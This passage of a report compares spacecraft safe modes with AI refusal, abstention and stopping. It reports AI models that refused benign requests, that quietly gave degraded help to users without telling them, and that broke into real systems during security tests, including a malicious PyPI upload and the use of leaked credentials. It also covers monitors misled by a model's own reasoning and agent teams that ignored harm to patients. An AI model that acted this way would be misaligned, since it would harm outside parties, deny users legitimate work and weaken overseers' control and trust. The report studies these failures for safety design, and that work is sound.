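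This leaves less margin for another problem. ESA's *BepiColombo orbiters to separate on 9–10 December* confirms that the two orbiters are still due to separate on the night of 9 December 2026. A week later, the European craft is due to drop the sunshield that protected Mio during the journey. Tanco thinks the changed orbit could make the weeks around Christmas and New Year difficult, and he doesn't know how well equipment that has aged for eight years in space will withstand the heat near Mercury. If all goes well, science operations will begin in April 2027, as ESA had already planned.

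Engineers found a workaround for the timing fault within days, and they will need it for every later burn. It protects against a fault they have now seen, but the next one may again come from a configuration that no spacecraft has flown.

### Diagnosing faults from a model

Parker's engineers decided before launch which symptoms would lead to which response. Another approach, model-based diagnosis, gives the software a description of how the spacecraft's parts connect and how each behaves when it is healthy or broken in a known way. The software uses this description to predict the sensor readings. If the real readings differ, it looks for the most likely set of failures that would explain them, then for a way to do the job without the broken parts.

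Suppose the software turns on a heater but the switch sensor still reads "off". A fixed monitor on that sensor would report a failed heater. The model also predicts that a working heater draws current and warms the tank, and the current and temperature readings are both rising. Either one component has failed, the switch sensor, or three have failed, the heater and both the current and temperature sensors. If each failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and they are independent, the single failure is a million times more likely.

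SOHO's operators needed this reasoning in 1998, when they switched off the wrong gyroscope. A model that included the gyroscopes, thrusters and Sun sensors might have pointed to the one that had stopped. But the arithmetic is reliable only if errors in the readings are independent. A fault in a shared power line could make the current and temperature readings wrong at once, and the model would have to include that line to account for this.

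NASA tested the idea in flight in May 1999 on Deep Space 1, a small craft for trying out new technology. A program called Remote Agent planned the craft's activities, carried them out and used a model to diagnose faults. When controllers simulated failures, it reactivated an electronics unit, identified a sensor that was giving false information, and switched to a control mode that didn't need a thruster that was stuck off. A conventional system might have responded to any of these faults by entering safe mode.

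The engineers had described each simulated fault in the model, so the experiment showed that the software could choose correctly among known failures, in flight and without help. It did not test how the software would respond to a failure outside the model, such as the salt that blocked Akatsuki's valve.

### Why added autonomy is harder to verify

Remote Agent's flight also produced the best-known example of the main objection to such systems. On the second day, the program failed to turn off the ion engine on schedule because two of its parts were each waiting for the other. This deadlock depended on an unlucky order of events and had not appeared in ground tests. It occurred outside the diagnosis software, which had worked. Controllers stopped the program, and it completed its remaining tests in a shorter run later that week.

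Part of the difficulty is the number of possible states. Parker has nine critical conditions and three safe modes, few enough that a test team can list every route between them. A model of 20 parts, each of which can be healthy or broken in two ways, has about 3.5 billion possible states, and the software may put together a response that nobody has examined for any of them. If testers assume that no more than two parts fail at once, 801 states remain. Simulating that many is feasible, though the spacecraft may behave differently in each state during cruise, during a burn and at low power. The assumption also excludes the kind of compounding failures that SOHO and NEAR suffered.

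Fixed monitors also interact with one another, so counting states doesn't show that they are the better choice. NEAR's protection consisted of simple rules, yet its investigators couldn't reproduce most of what it did. A model at least puts the engineers' assumptions in one place where others can check them. Several missions can reuse the same diagnostic program, though each still has to get its own model right.

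Neither approach removes timing errors. Two years before the flight, NASA analysts had found a flaw like Remote Agent's in another part of its code, using a program that systematically searches the possible orders of events. Such a search can find faults that thousands of ordinary test runs miss, but it is impractical for large programs, so engineers usually have to limit it to a simplified version or a few critical parts. The link between attitude control and thrusters, where BepiColombo's commands went out of sync, would be a sensible choice.

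Remote Agent's team also kept Deep Space 1's ordinary fault protection running underneath the experiment, and controllers could shut the new program down with a command. A mission can adopt model-based diagnosis in the same way, letting the software try to keep the craft working but having a simpler, separately tested safe mode take over if power, temperature or attitude goes outside set limits. This limits the harm from a wrong diagnosis during cruise. It helps much less during a burn or a close pass of the Sun, when a correct diagnosis matters most and switching to safe mode can itself lose the mission.

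## AI systems that refuse, abstain or stop, 2023–2026

A spacecraft in trouble usually stops its work and waits for instructions from Earth. Builders of AI systems can choose among several protective responses, such as refusing, abstaining or stopping, and each means giving up something different.

| Response | Reason for holding back | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The system judges the request harmful | No help, or help with only the safe part |
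| Abstention | The system is too uncertain to answer or act | "I don't know", or an unfinished task |
| Asking a person | Someone else has the missing information or authority | A question, then the finished work |
| Pausing | The next step needs approval, or conditions are wrong | A delay |
| Falling back | A safeguard flags the request | An answer from a more limited model |

These five responses overlap in practice, since an agent often pauses to ask a question. How much they disrupt the work also depends on who is available. A question takes a minute if the user is at the screen, but it can hold up the work overnight if the user has gone to bed. A system can trigger any of the five unnecessarily, but it can also miss a hazard by carrying on.

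### Needless refusals

Systematic measurement of false refusals began with *XSTest* (2023), a set of safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. It attributes many of the refusals to models being oversensitive to particular words. One version of Meta's Llama 2 model dismissed a question about how to blow up a balloon as "not meaningful". *OR-Bench* (2024) generated such prompts automatically so that researchers could test models on far more of them. It counts a refusal as needless if the model could have given a safe and helpful answer. In one borderline example, a shopkeeper asks about popular shoplifting methods in order to watch for them. A thief could send the same message, so a model can't tell from the message alone who is asking.

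Developers now report refusals in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's tests. The 2026 cards describe needless refusals as rare. In June, Anthropic reported very low rates for its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. In July, it reported that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates of any recent model and also gave harmless responses to harmful requests at a high rate. Anthropic's tests in late 2025 had found that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05%.

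A model can easily achieve a low rate of needless refusals by refusing less of everything, so the rate means little without the matching figure for harmful requests. Mythos 5.1, in September, rarely refused needlessly but did somewhat worse than Mythos 5 on harmful requests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra improved on both counts over GPT-5.6 Sol. Changing the refusal threshold alone can't improve both, so Astra must have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, at least on OpenAI's tests.

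OpenAI has also made refusal less absolute. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety policy allows. A shopkeeper asking about shoplifting, for instance, could learn what to look out for without learning how to defeat a security tag. The training made the model more helpful and its remaining safety failures less severe. Safety improved most on requests that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes.

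### Rerouting flagged requests

These tests measure refusals by the model itself, but separate programs called classifiers may also screen users' requests and the answers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers sent certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. An Anthropic executive said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected to reroute some legitimate work, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

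A user whose harmless request goes to a weaker model still gets an answer, so a false trigger does less harm than a refusal would. Under the *C*/(*sL*) rule, a less harmful response is justified on weaker suspicions. But the fallback didn't always operate. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the fallback on roughly 8% of tasks, while another firm, Vals AI, got refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The same article explains that developers using Anthropic's programming interface got no answer to flagged requests unless they had turned the fallback on.

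Users soon complained. According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling said he was switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". Anthropic said the switch happened in under 5% of sessions overall. These reports can both be accurate, because the model can be almost unusable for one group even if the average rate across all users is low.

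False triggers are hard to avoid when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag about 100 harmless requests for each dangerous one. The designers would have to cut the rate of wrong flags to about 0.01% to get one harmless request flagged for each dangerous one.

Anthropic first made the screening stricter, bringing Fable 5 back on 1 July with a new classifier after a method of getting around its safeguards had prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocked that method in over 99% of cases. Montti (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* that the classifier might cause more false positives. In August, Anthropic cut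 the biology blocks by about 85% but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

The classifiers on Opus 5 suggest that earlier ones were broader than necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the share of one benchmark's tasks that triggered them fell from 42% to 5%, with little change in resistance to attack. For Fable 5.1, in September, Anthropic kept a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking. Its classifiers produced false alarms less often than Fable 5's had at launch, but more often than Opus 5's. The shopkeeper's message included no evidence of who was asking, but Anthropic lets some users provide it through verification. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations doing beneficial security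 or biomedical work can apply for Mythos, the same model without Fable's strong safeguards.

Some fallbacks operated without the user's knowledge. According to lex-au's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, users found in September 2025 that ChatGPT was switching some conversations to a different model without notice. OpenAI had announced a routing system for people in acute distress, but had not publicly linked it to that model. Anthropic went further with Fable 5, which, according to its system card, would give less effective help with building advanced language models without notifying the user. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his weblog that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and agreed to make the limits visible. A user who doesn't know about a fallback can't report a false trigger, rephrase the request or take it elsewhere.

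### When a guess beats "I don't know"

Many tests discourage abstention by giving a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why models keep stating falsehoods confidently. It calls for developers to change the scoring of the leading benchmarks, because adding a few new tests for made-up answers would leave the main incentive in place.

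Their rule sets a confidence threshold, *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model is right with probability *p*, its expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

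| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score from answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time will answer at a threshold of 75% and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. The rule also gives abstention a score of zero, although a user who needed an answer loses something. If an abstention loses half a point and a wrong answer loses 3, the break-even confidence falls from 75% to 62.5%.

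*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises or outdated information. Larger models did little better. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which the training targeted. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models had an internal representation of whether a problem was solvable, yet often failed to abstain when it wasn't. This fits the argument about incentives but doesn't prove it. Training that rewards only final answers doesn't reward a model for acting on such a signal. Both studies predate the current models.

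### Giving agents permission to quit

An agent that guesses can do more damage than a chatbot, because it may send money or unlock a door. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would be safer if they could quit. They ran 12 models through 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. Each instruction was innocent but left out something important, and the simulator made trouble more likely. In one task, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, and the agent risks letting in the wrong person.

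Each model worked under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention quitting, the second said the agent could quit at any time, and the third required it to quit if it needed more information or couldn't rule out harm. Another language model scored the results for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Permission to quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. The requirement raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

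| Model | Safety, baseline to explicit rule | Helpfulness, baseline to explicit rule | Tasks it quit under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 to 2.22 | 1.05 to 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 to 1.87 | 1.16 to 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 to 2.11 | 1.96 to 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 to 0.41 | 0.78 to 0.81 | 0% |

The average loss of helpfulness combines a fall of about 0.10 among the six proprietary models, which gained most in safety, with a rise of about 0.04 among the open-weight models, which seldom quit. Quitting also reduced helpfulness little because most of the agents were already doing badly, with baseline helpfulness around 1 out of 3.

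Every task in the experiment contained a gap or a trap, so the results give almost no evidence about false triggers, meaning how often an agent under the strict rule would abandon ordinary, well-specified work. An agent that literally followed an order to quit whenever it couldn't rule out harm would not send most e-mails. GPT-5 is the encouraging case, because it had the best baseline and still gained 0.33 in safety while quitting only one task in eight.

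### How often a coding agent asks

In ordinary use, agents stop to ask questions more often than they quit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Cosmic, a software company, Anthropic's figures show that on the most complex tasks the agent asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and the user interrupted it in 7.1%.

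Not all of the agent's stops were signs of doubt. Anthropic's analysis sorted the common reasons as follows:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

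Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as a planning mode affect the count. Claude itself did the sorting. To measure these errors, someone would have to judge for each stop whether the work would have gone wrong without it, and for each uninterrupted run whether a question would have helped.

As users gain experience, they move from approving every step to watching for trouble, so the agent makes more of the decisions about when to stop. Newer users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

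### Agents that discounted the evidence

Some agents carried on when they should have stopped. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model attacks a fictional target to find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. They also didn't specify which systems the model could attack. In its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. The later assessment, from September, withdrew that explanation as too generous.

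Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. They were probably scanners that security companies run to catch such packages. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the company's live database.

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 clearly labelled incoming evidence as real about 1% of the time. Anthropic then showed the same evidence, one item at a time, to fresh copies of the model without the task history. These copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, so the model could read the evidence correctly, but not during the task.

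Recognising the danger didn't reliably stop the model either. Anthropic replayed the moment when it settled on the upload, adding stronger signs that the system was real. The model then noted that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still went ahead at about the same rate, 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated substitute.

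Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target as real, but mistakenly treated it as part of the exercise. The model's behaviour changed in response to evidence that the attack was unauthorised, but not to evidence that the company was real. In replays, it kept interacting with the company's system 69% of the time. That fell to 23% after a notice on the system prohibited access, and to zero after an explicit message from the operator.

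### Exits, reminders and monitors

Two of the incidents show that an agent's behaviour can depend heavily on whether it has a working way to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and gave the command to abort, but an error in the test software made the command fail. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a stranger's machine while looking for another route.

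An unreleased research model's target machine shut down on schedule during a task. The model concluded that the internet it could reach was a sealed replica, attacked a neighbouring system, and stopped when it identified a real company's name. In replays from the same point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When Anthropic replayed the episode with an added instruction that allowed the model to end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason, it quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

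Reminders became less effective within a few turns. When Anthropic inserted a message restricting Mythos 5 to the systems named in its task, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the message came immediately before its next move, but in only 40% if three of the model's own turns came in between. A rule given at the start of a 30-hour job may therefore have little effect by the end.

Outside monitors might have caught what the models missed. One that reviews activity afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it also read the model's reasoning and accepted the claim that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A classifier that screens a coding agent's actions as they happen would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked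 all three runs almost immediately. However, they react to the description of a hacking exercise and would block a properly isolated one too, so Anthropic leaves them off in such tests.

Part of the problem may stem from Anthropic's decision to release the more usable of two versions of Mythos 5. One version was trained on impossible tasks in which only accepting failure earned a reward. The other was trained without those tasks and penalised for unnecessary clarifying questions. Staff found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers it a mistake to have left out the impossible tasks. In a later comparison, a version with more training of this kind scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, against 4.1 for the released model. Nobody has published a test of the penalty on questions by itself, so its contribution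 is unknown.

Newer models hold back more often. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. When a task was impossible without crossing the boundary of the test environment, the three models tried to cross it in 59%, 15% and 0% of runs, respectively. In every harmful run of the simulated exercise, the model had described its surroundings, correctly this time, as at least partly fake. The figures may therefore overstate what the models would do on a system they believed was real. They could also understate it if models behave better when tested.

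### Hazards that nobody in a team owns

An agent may also ignore a hazard because it lies outside the agent's assigned part of the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, they had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No software could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

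The agents therefore had to choose between safety and savings, and the teams favoured savings much more than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The gap doesn't simply grow with a model's ability, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five on another task.

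Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program and check whether it harmed patients. When they did find harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Each agent was following its instructions, and an agent that rewrites other agents' work uninvited can also cause problems.

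The gap closed reliably when the manager wrote a safety specification and one agent was assigned to make the whole system safe and allowed to change any part of it. A group chat and reviews by other agents did not reliably close it. Appointing that agent without the specification helped with three of the models but had uneven results with the other two. An agent needs to know what counts as a hazard and have the authority to act on it.

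### Waymo's cars in the dark

The clearest recent case of a cautious fallback causing harm came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes first ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could handle them.

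A queue like this can grow quickly from a small shortfall. If staff can answer 10 requests a minute and 12 arrive, the queue grows by two cars a minute. After 55 minutes, 110 cars are standing still, and the last of them will wait 11 minutes.

Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that lights began to fail around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, so staff had to retrieve cars by hand in fewer than 64. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and Waymo says it can't tell whether a car really needed help without reviewing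 each stop.

The stops caused problems even though a high share of the cars eventually drove on. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that a car waiting several minutes in a junction blocks everyone behind it, including other Waymos. It suggested that untangling them may require treating the fleet as one system, so that staff can move particular cars first. Waymo told regulators that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The people who could have cleared the cars were hard to reach for the same reason that the cars had stopped. The city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline, and one caller waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

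Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. It has now added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that a manager told city officials the cars no longer need to request confirmation at dark lights in such an area. This removes the queue of requests, but also a check on each crossing. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage without that check, though Waymo hasn't said how many a remote worker confirmed or how often the worker told the car to wait.

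## What carries over from spacecraft to AI agents

Gunndu compares spacecraft with AI agents in *Spacecraft Don't Trust Their Own Code. Neither Should Your AI Agent*, an undated post for programmers. The post borrows a European standard with four levels of spacecraft autonomy. At the lowest, the craft needs a command for every action, and at the highest it makes its own plans. Gunndu would start every agent at the lowest level and promote it as it proves reliable, and would add a separate layer of fixed rules that can block any action. The post doesn't discuss the downsides of safe mode.

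*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a forum post, asks whether established safety engineering applies to advanced AI at all. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) discusses watchdog timers and simple backup controllers that can override complex ones. It calls adapting them to language models an open question, because a model's failures come from faulty reasoning, not broken hardware.

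The spacecraft cases suggest five more specific lessons. They are arguments from analogy, and the evidence from agents supports some better than others.

### Set triggers by what stopping costs at that moment

New Horizons lost little by entering safe mode ten days before Pluto, but the same response at closest approach would have lost the encounter. Suppose an AI agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database. Stopping while it copies them wastes 15 minutes. Stopping after it has switched off the old database, but before the new one works, leaves the staff without any records and wastes 20 hours of work. If an unanswered fault would waste 100 hours and stopping always prevents that, the *C*/(*sL*) rule puts the trigger point at a fault probability of 0.25% during the copying and 20% during the switch.

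*Physical AI* (2026) makes a similar point about robots. A robot arm holding a heavy load may have to put it down before it can safely stop.

This lesson carries over, but agents are harder to plan for. Engineers know the date of an orbit insertion years ahead, while an agent often makes up its plan as it works. Builders can instead set limits by type of action, such as deleting, paying or sending. They also have to consider *L*, because continuing could often do the most damage just when stopping would do the most harm.

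Often the best remedy is to check for trouble just before a step that the agent can't safely leave half done. Builders can also keep such steps few and short, which lowers *C* in advance, much as BepiColombo's slow approach did at Mercury.

### Design and test the stopped state

NASA requires a craft in a safe state to be stable enough that it doesn't urgently need commands. Mars Global Surveyor's emergency mode didn't meet this requirement because it overheated a battery.

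An agent can easily stop in an unsafe state. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* gives the example of an agent that stops after inviting two people to a five-person meeting. It suggests that the agent prepare a fallback before it starts, such as a script to tell those two people that the meeting might not happen.

Databases have a stronger protection called a transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. But *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that one task may change files, a database and a web service, each of which keeps its own record of earlier versions or none. If several agents share these systems, undoing one agent's work must not undo another's.

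*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that handles an agent's actions according to whether they can be undone. Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel, then e-mails a confirmation. It can get a refund for the flight and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it can't recall the e-mail. The software lets the bookings go ahead, cancels them if a later step fails, and holds the e-mail until everything else has succeeded.

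In simulated retail customer-service tasks with a 30% chance of a fault at each use of a tool, Atomix completed 57% of the tasks cleanly, while six other methods completed between 0% and 7%. But simply saving the agent's progress and replaying it did about as well, at 53%, a difference of one task in 30. The benefit was clearer in a separate e-mail test, where Atomix held back all 500 e-mails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should. This works only if someone has correctly labelled e-mail as irreversible.

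Builders also need to test what happens after a stop, which NEAR's team never did for an aborted burn. They can run the agent on a copy of the real system, interrupt it after each step and inspect what it leaves behind. People also need to practice working without the agent. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises companies to hold discussions of this every quarter and full drills twice a year.

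An agent may not need to stop completely. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) proposes restricted modes, such as letting an agent read but not write. A hospital agent that tried to open the records of patients its clinician doesn't treat could lose the ability to change data but still summarise the charts it was allowed to see. Parker Solar Probe's levels of normal operation serve a similar purpose.

Designers can rely on doing nothing as a fallback only if they have checked that it is safe. *LeLaR* (2025) describes an AI program that controlled a small satellite's orientation in orbit inside a "safety cage" of fixed rules. The satellite could safely switch off its actuators and tumble because the solar panels along its sides still produced enough power. On many other spacecraft, tumbling would drain the batteries.

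### Look for independent signs of trouble

Both of Rosetta's star trackers mistook the same dust for stars, and the craft detected the problem by comparing their readings with those of its gyroscopes. When one AI model checks another, both can likewise fail for the same reason. OpenAI warns that hidden instructions in a document might hijack both the agent and the model monitoring it, so nobody would learn of the attack. A monitor can also fail without an attacker. The one that reviewed Claude Mythos 5's break-in missed almost everything when it could read the model's own mistaken explanation.

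Suppose an agent receives an invoice with a new bank account number. A second model that reads the same invoice is unlikely to detect fraud. Checking the account number against the company's records, or calling the supplier at a phone number already on file, provides independent evidence.

This lesson carries over well, but not every response should wait for two signs. If two independent monitors each catch 95% of hazards, requiring both to agree will catch only about 90%. JPL asks for agreement between sensors when a false response would be severe. For a response as mild as pausing one payment, a single sign may be enough.

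### One hazard in 10,000 tasks

Suppose an agent carries out a million tasks, of which 100 are hazardous. A monitor that catches 95% of the hazardous tasks and gives a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones would raise 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. False alarms also far outnumber true ones for the classifiers that screen users' requests.

The monitor can still be useful at these odds. About 0.94% of its alarms are real, so a person who spends ten minutes reviewing each one will spend about 18 hours, on average, per real hazard. If that person always makes the right decision, reviewing every alarm is worthwhile as long as a hazard would do more harm than losing those 18 hours.

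Running a lightweight automatic check before the alarm reaches a person changes the result. The table compares two checks. One is independent of the monitor and confirms 80% of true alarms but only 5% of false ones. The other mostly repeats the monitor's reasoning, so it confirms 80% of all alarms, whether true or false.

| Per million tasks | No second check | Independent check | Check that repeats the monitor |
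|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms reaching a person | 95 | 76 | 76 |
| False alarms reaching a person | 9,999 | 500 | 7,999 |
| False alarms for each true one | 105 | 6.6 | 105 |
| Hazards missed | 5 | 24 | 24 |
| Time spent on review | 1,682 hours | 96 hours | 1,346 hours |

Compared with having a person review every alarm, the independent check saves 1,586 hours of review but misses 19 more hazards. On these figures, the check is better if missing one hazard is less bad than spending about 83 hours on review. For more serious hazards, it is better to have a person review every alarm. The repetitive check misses just as many hazards as the independent one, and the alarms that remain are no more likely to be real than before.

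This calculation assumes that reviewers stay alert. After many false alarms, people may respond more slowly or stop taking alarms seriously, an effect known as alarm fatigue. That could easily happen with the monitor in this example, because 99% of its alarms are false.

OpenAI warns that people who have to approve many actions must decide quickly, and that their approval can become a "rubber stamp". *Agentic AI for autonomous anomaly management in complex systems* (2025) says that false alarms erode trust in automation. Neither source measures the size of the effect it describes.

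Alarm fatigue may partly explain why SOHO's operators disbelieved a correct alarm from Gyro B after an earlier false one, but they were also in a hurry. The evidence from coding agents is just as ambiguous. Experienced users of Claude Code may approve fewer steps individually because they are tired of harmless requests, but they also interrupt the agent more often, so they may have found a better way to supervise it.

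If fatigue is strong, the independent check could be worth having even for serious hazards. If reviewers who face 10,000 alarms recognise only half of the real ones, they would stop 47 or 48 of the 100 hazards. If the check cut the alarms to fewer than 600 and reviewers stayed fully alert, they would stop 76, even though the check would wrongly dismiss 19.

### Shorten recovery as well as reducing triggers

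Galileo's team cut its recovery time from 31 days to less than a week during 1991, before anyone had stopped the resets from triggering safe mode. Halving the length of each stop saves as much time as halving the number of false triggers, without letting more hazards through.

For an agent, most of the delay may come from waiting for a person. If the agent stops at 11 p.m. and its user spends two minutes answering at 8 a.m., a faster diagnosis would save less than two minutes, but sending the question to a colleague on duty could save nearly nine hours.

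The agent also doesn't need to throw away all its work. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) describes a coding agent whose user changes the instructions while it is reading a program. The old plan has to stop at once and its output must not reach the user, but the agent's processing of the program so far is still useful. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly advises builders to ask in advance whether they can undo each potentially damaging action and limit how far the damage spreads.

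Resuming too soon can do more harm than the original fault. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied agents that wrote programs to use simulated shopping, mail and payment services. Sometimes a program failed after some of its actions had taken effect, and the agent then rewrote the program and continued.

In 30 of 143 such cases, the recovery did harm. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated the rate of harm at 24.6%, with a margin of error from about 16% to 34%. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated something the agent had already done. Others emptied a shopping cart the user had filled earlier or ordered the wrong product. None of the 30 agents had repaired the harm by the end of the run.

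These failures came from ordinary programming errors, not from orders to stop. Most involved shopping tasks and older or small models, so the rate may be quite different for current agents. The study still shows why an agent needs to know, before it resumes, which actions have already taken effect. *Physical AI* adds that a system should return to normal only when there is evidence that the original problem is gone. SOHO's team handed control back to the computer without checking that Gyro A was spinning.

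### Record and review every trigger

The JPL database can't provide a false-trigger rate for spacecraft, but developers of AI agents should be able to calculate one for their agents because they can often replay the runs. Trofimov and Novikov reproduced all 200 of their sampled runs, then compared the simulated services' data before the failure, just after it and at the end of the run.

A developer could similarly let a copy of a stopped agent continue in a sealed test system to see whether it would have done harm. The answer wouldn't always be clear. Two AI reviewers in the study agreed on whether an agent had done harm in 169 of the 200 runs, and people had to help settle the rest. Language models can also act differently each time, so one harmless replay doesn't prove that the alarm was false.

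The log should be stored where the agent can't change it and a shutdown can't erase it, since NEAR lost its records when a protective response turned off the recorders. It should also include near misses and rejected actions, which *Physical AI* recommends as early signs that safety margins are shrinking. Keeping such logs creates a privacy risk, because they may contain users' confidential data.

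Developers can't measure how many hazards the monitor misses by reviewing its alarms. In the earlier example, the monitor misses 5 hazards among almost 990,000 tasks that raise no alarm. A random check of 1,000 of those tasks would have about a 1 in 200 chance of finding one. Developers need to plant hazards instead, as JPL's board recommended after the loss of Mars Polar Lander.

### Where the comparison breaks down

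Safe mode mainly protects the spacecraft, while an agent's mistakes often hurt people who never chose to use the agent. The operator bears most of the burden when an agent stops, but may bear little of the harm if it continues. If outsiders suffer nine tenths of the loss and the operator leaves their share out of *L*, the *C*/(*sL*) rule gives a trigger point ten times too high.

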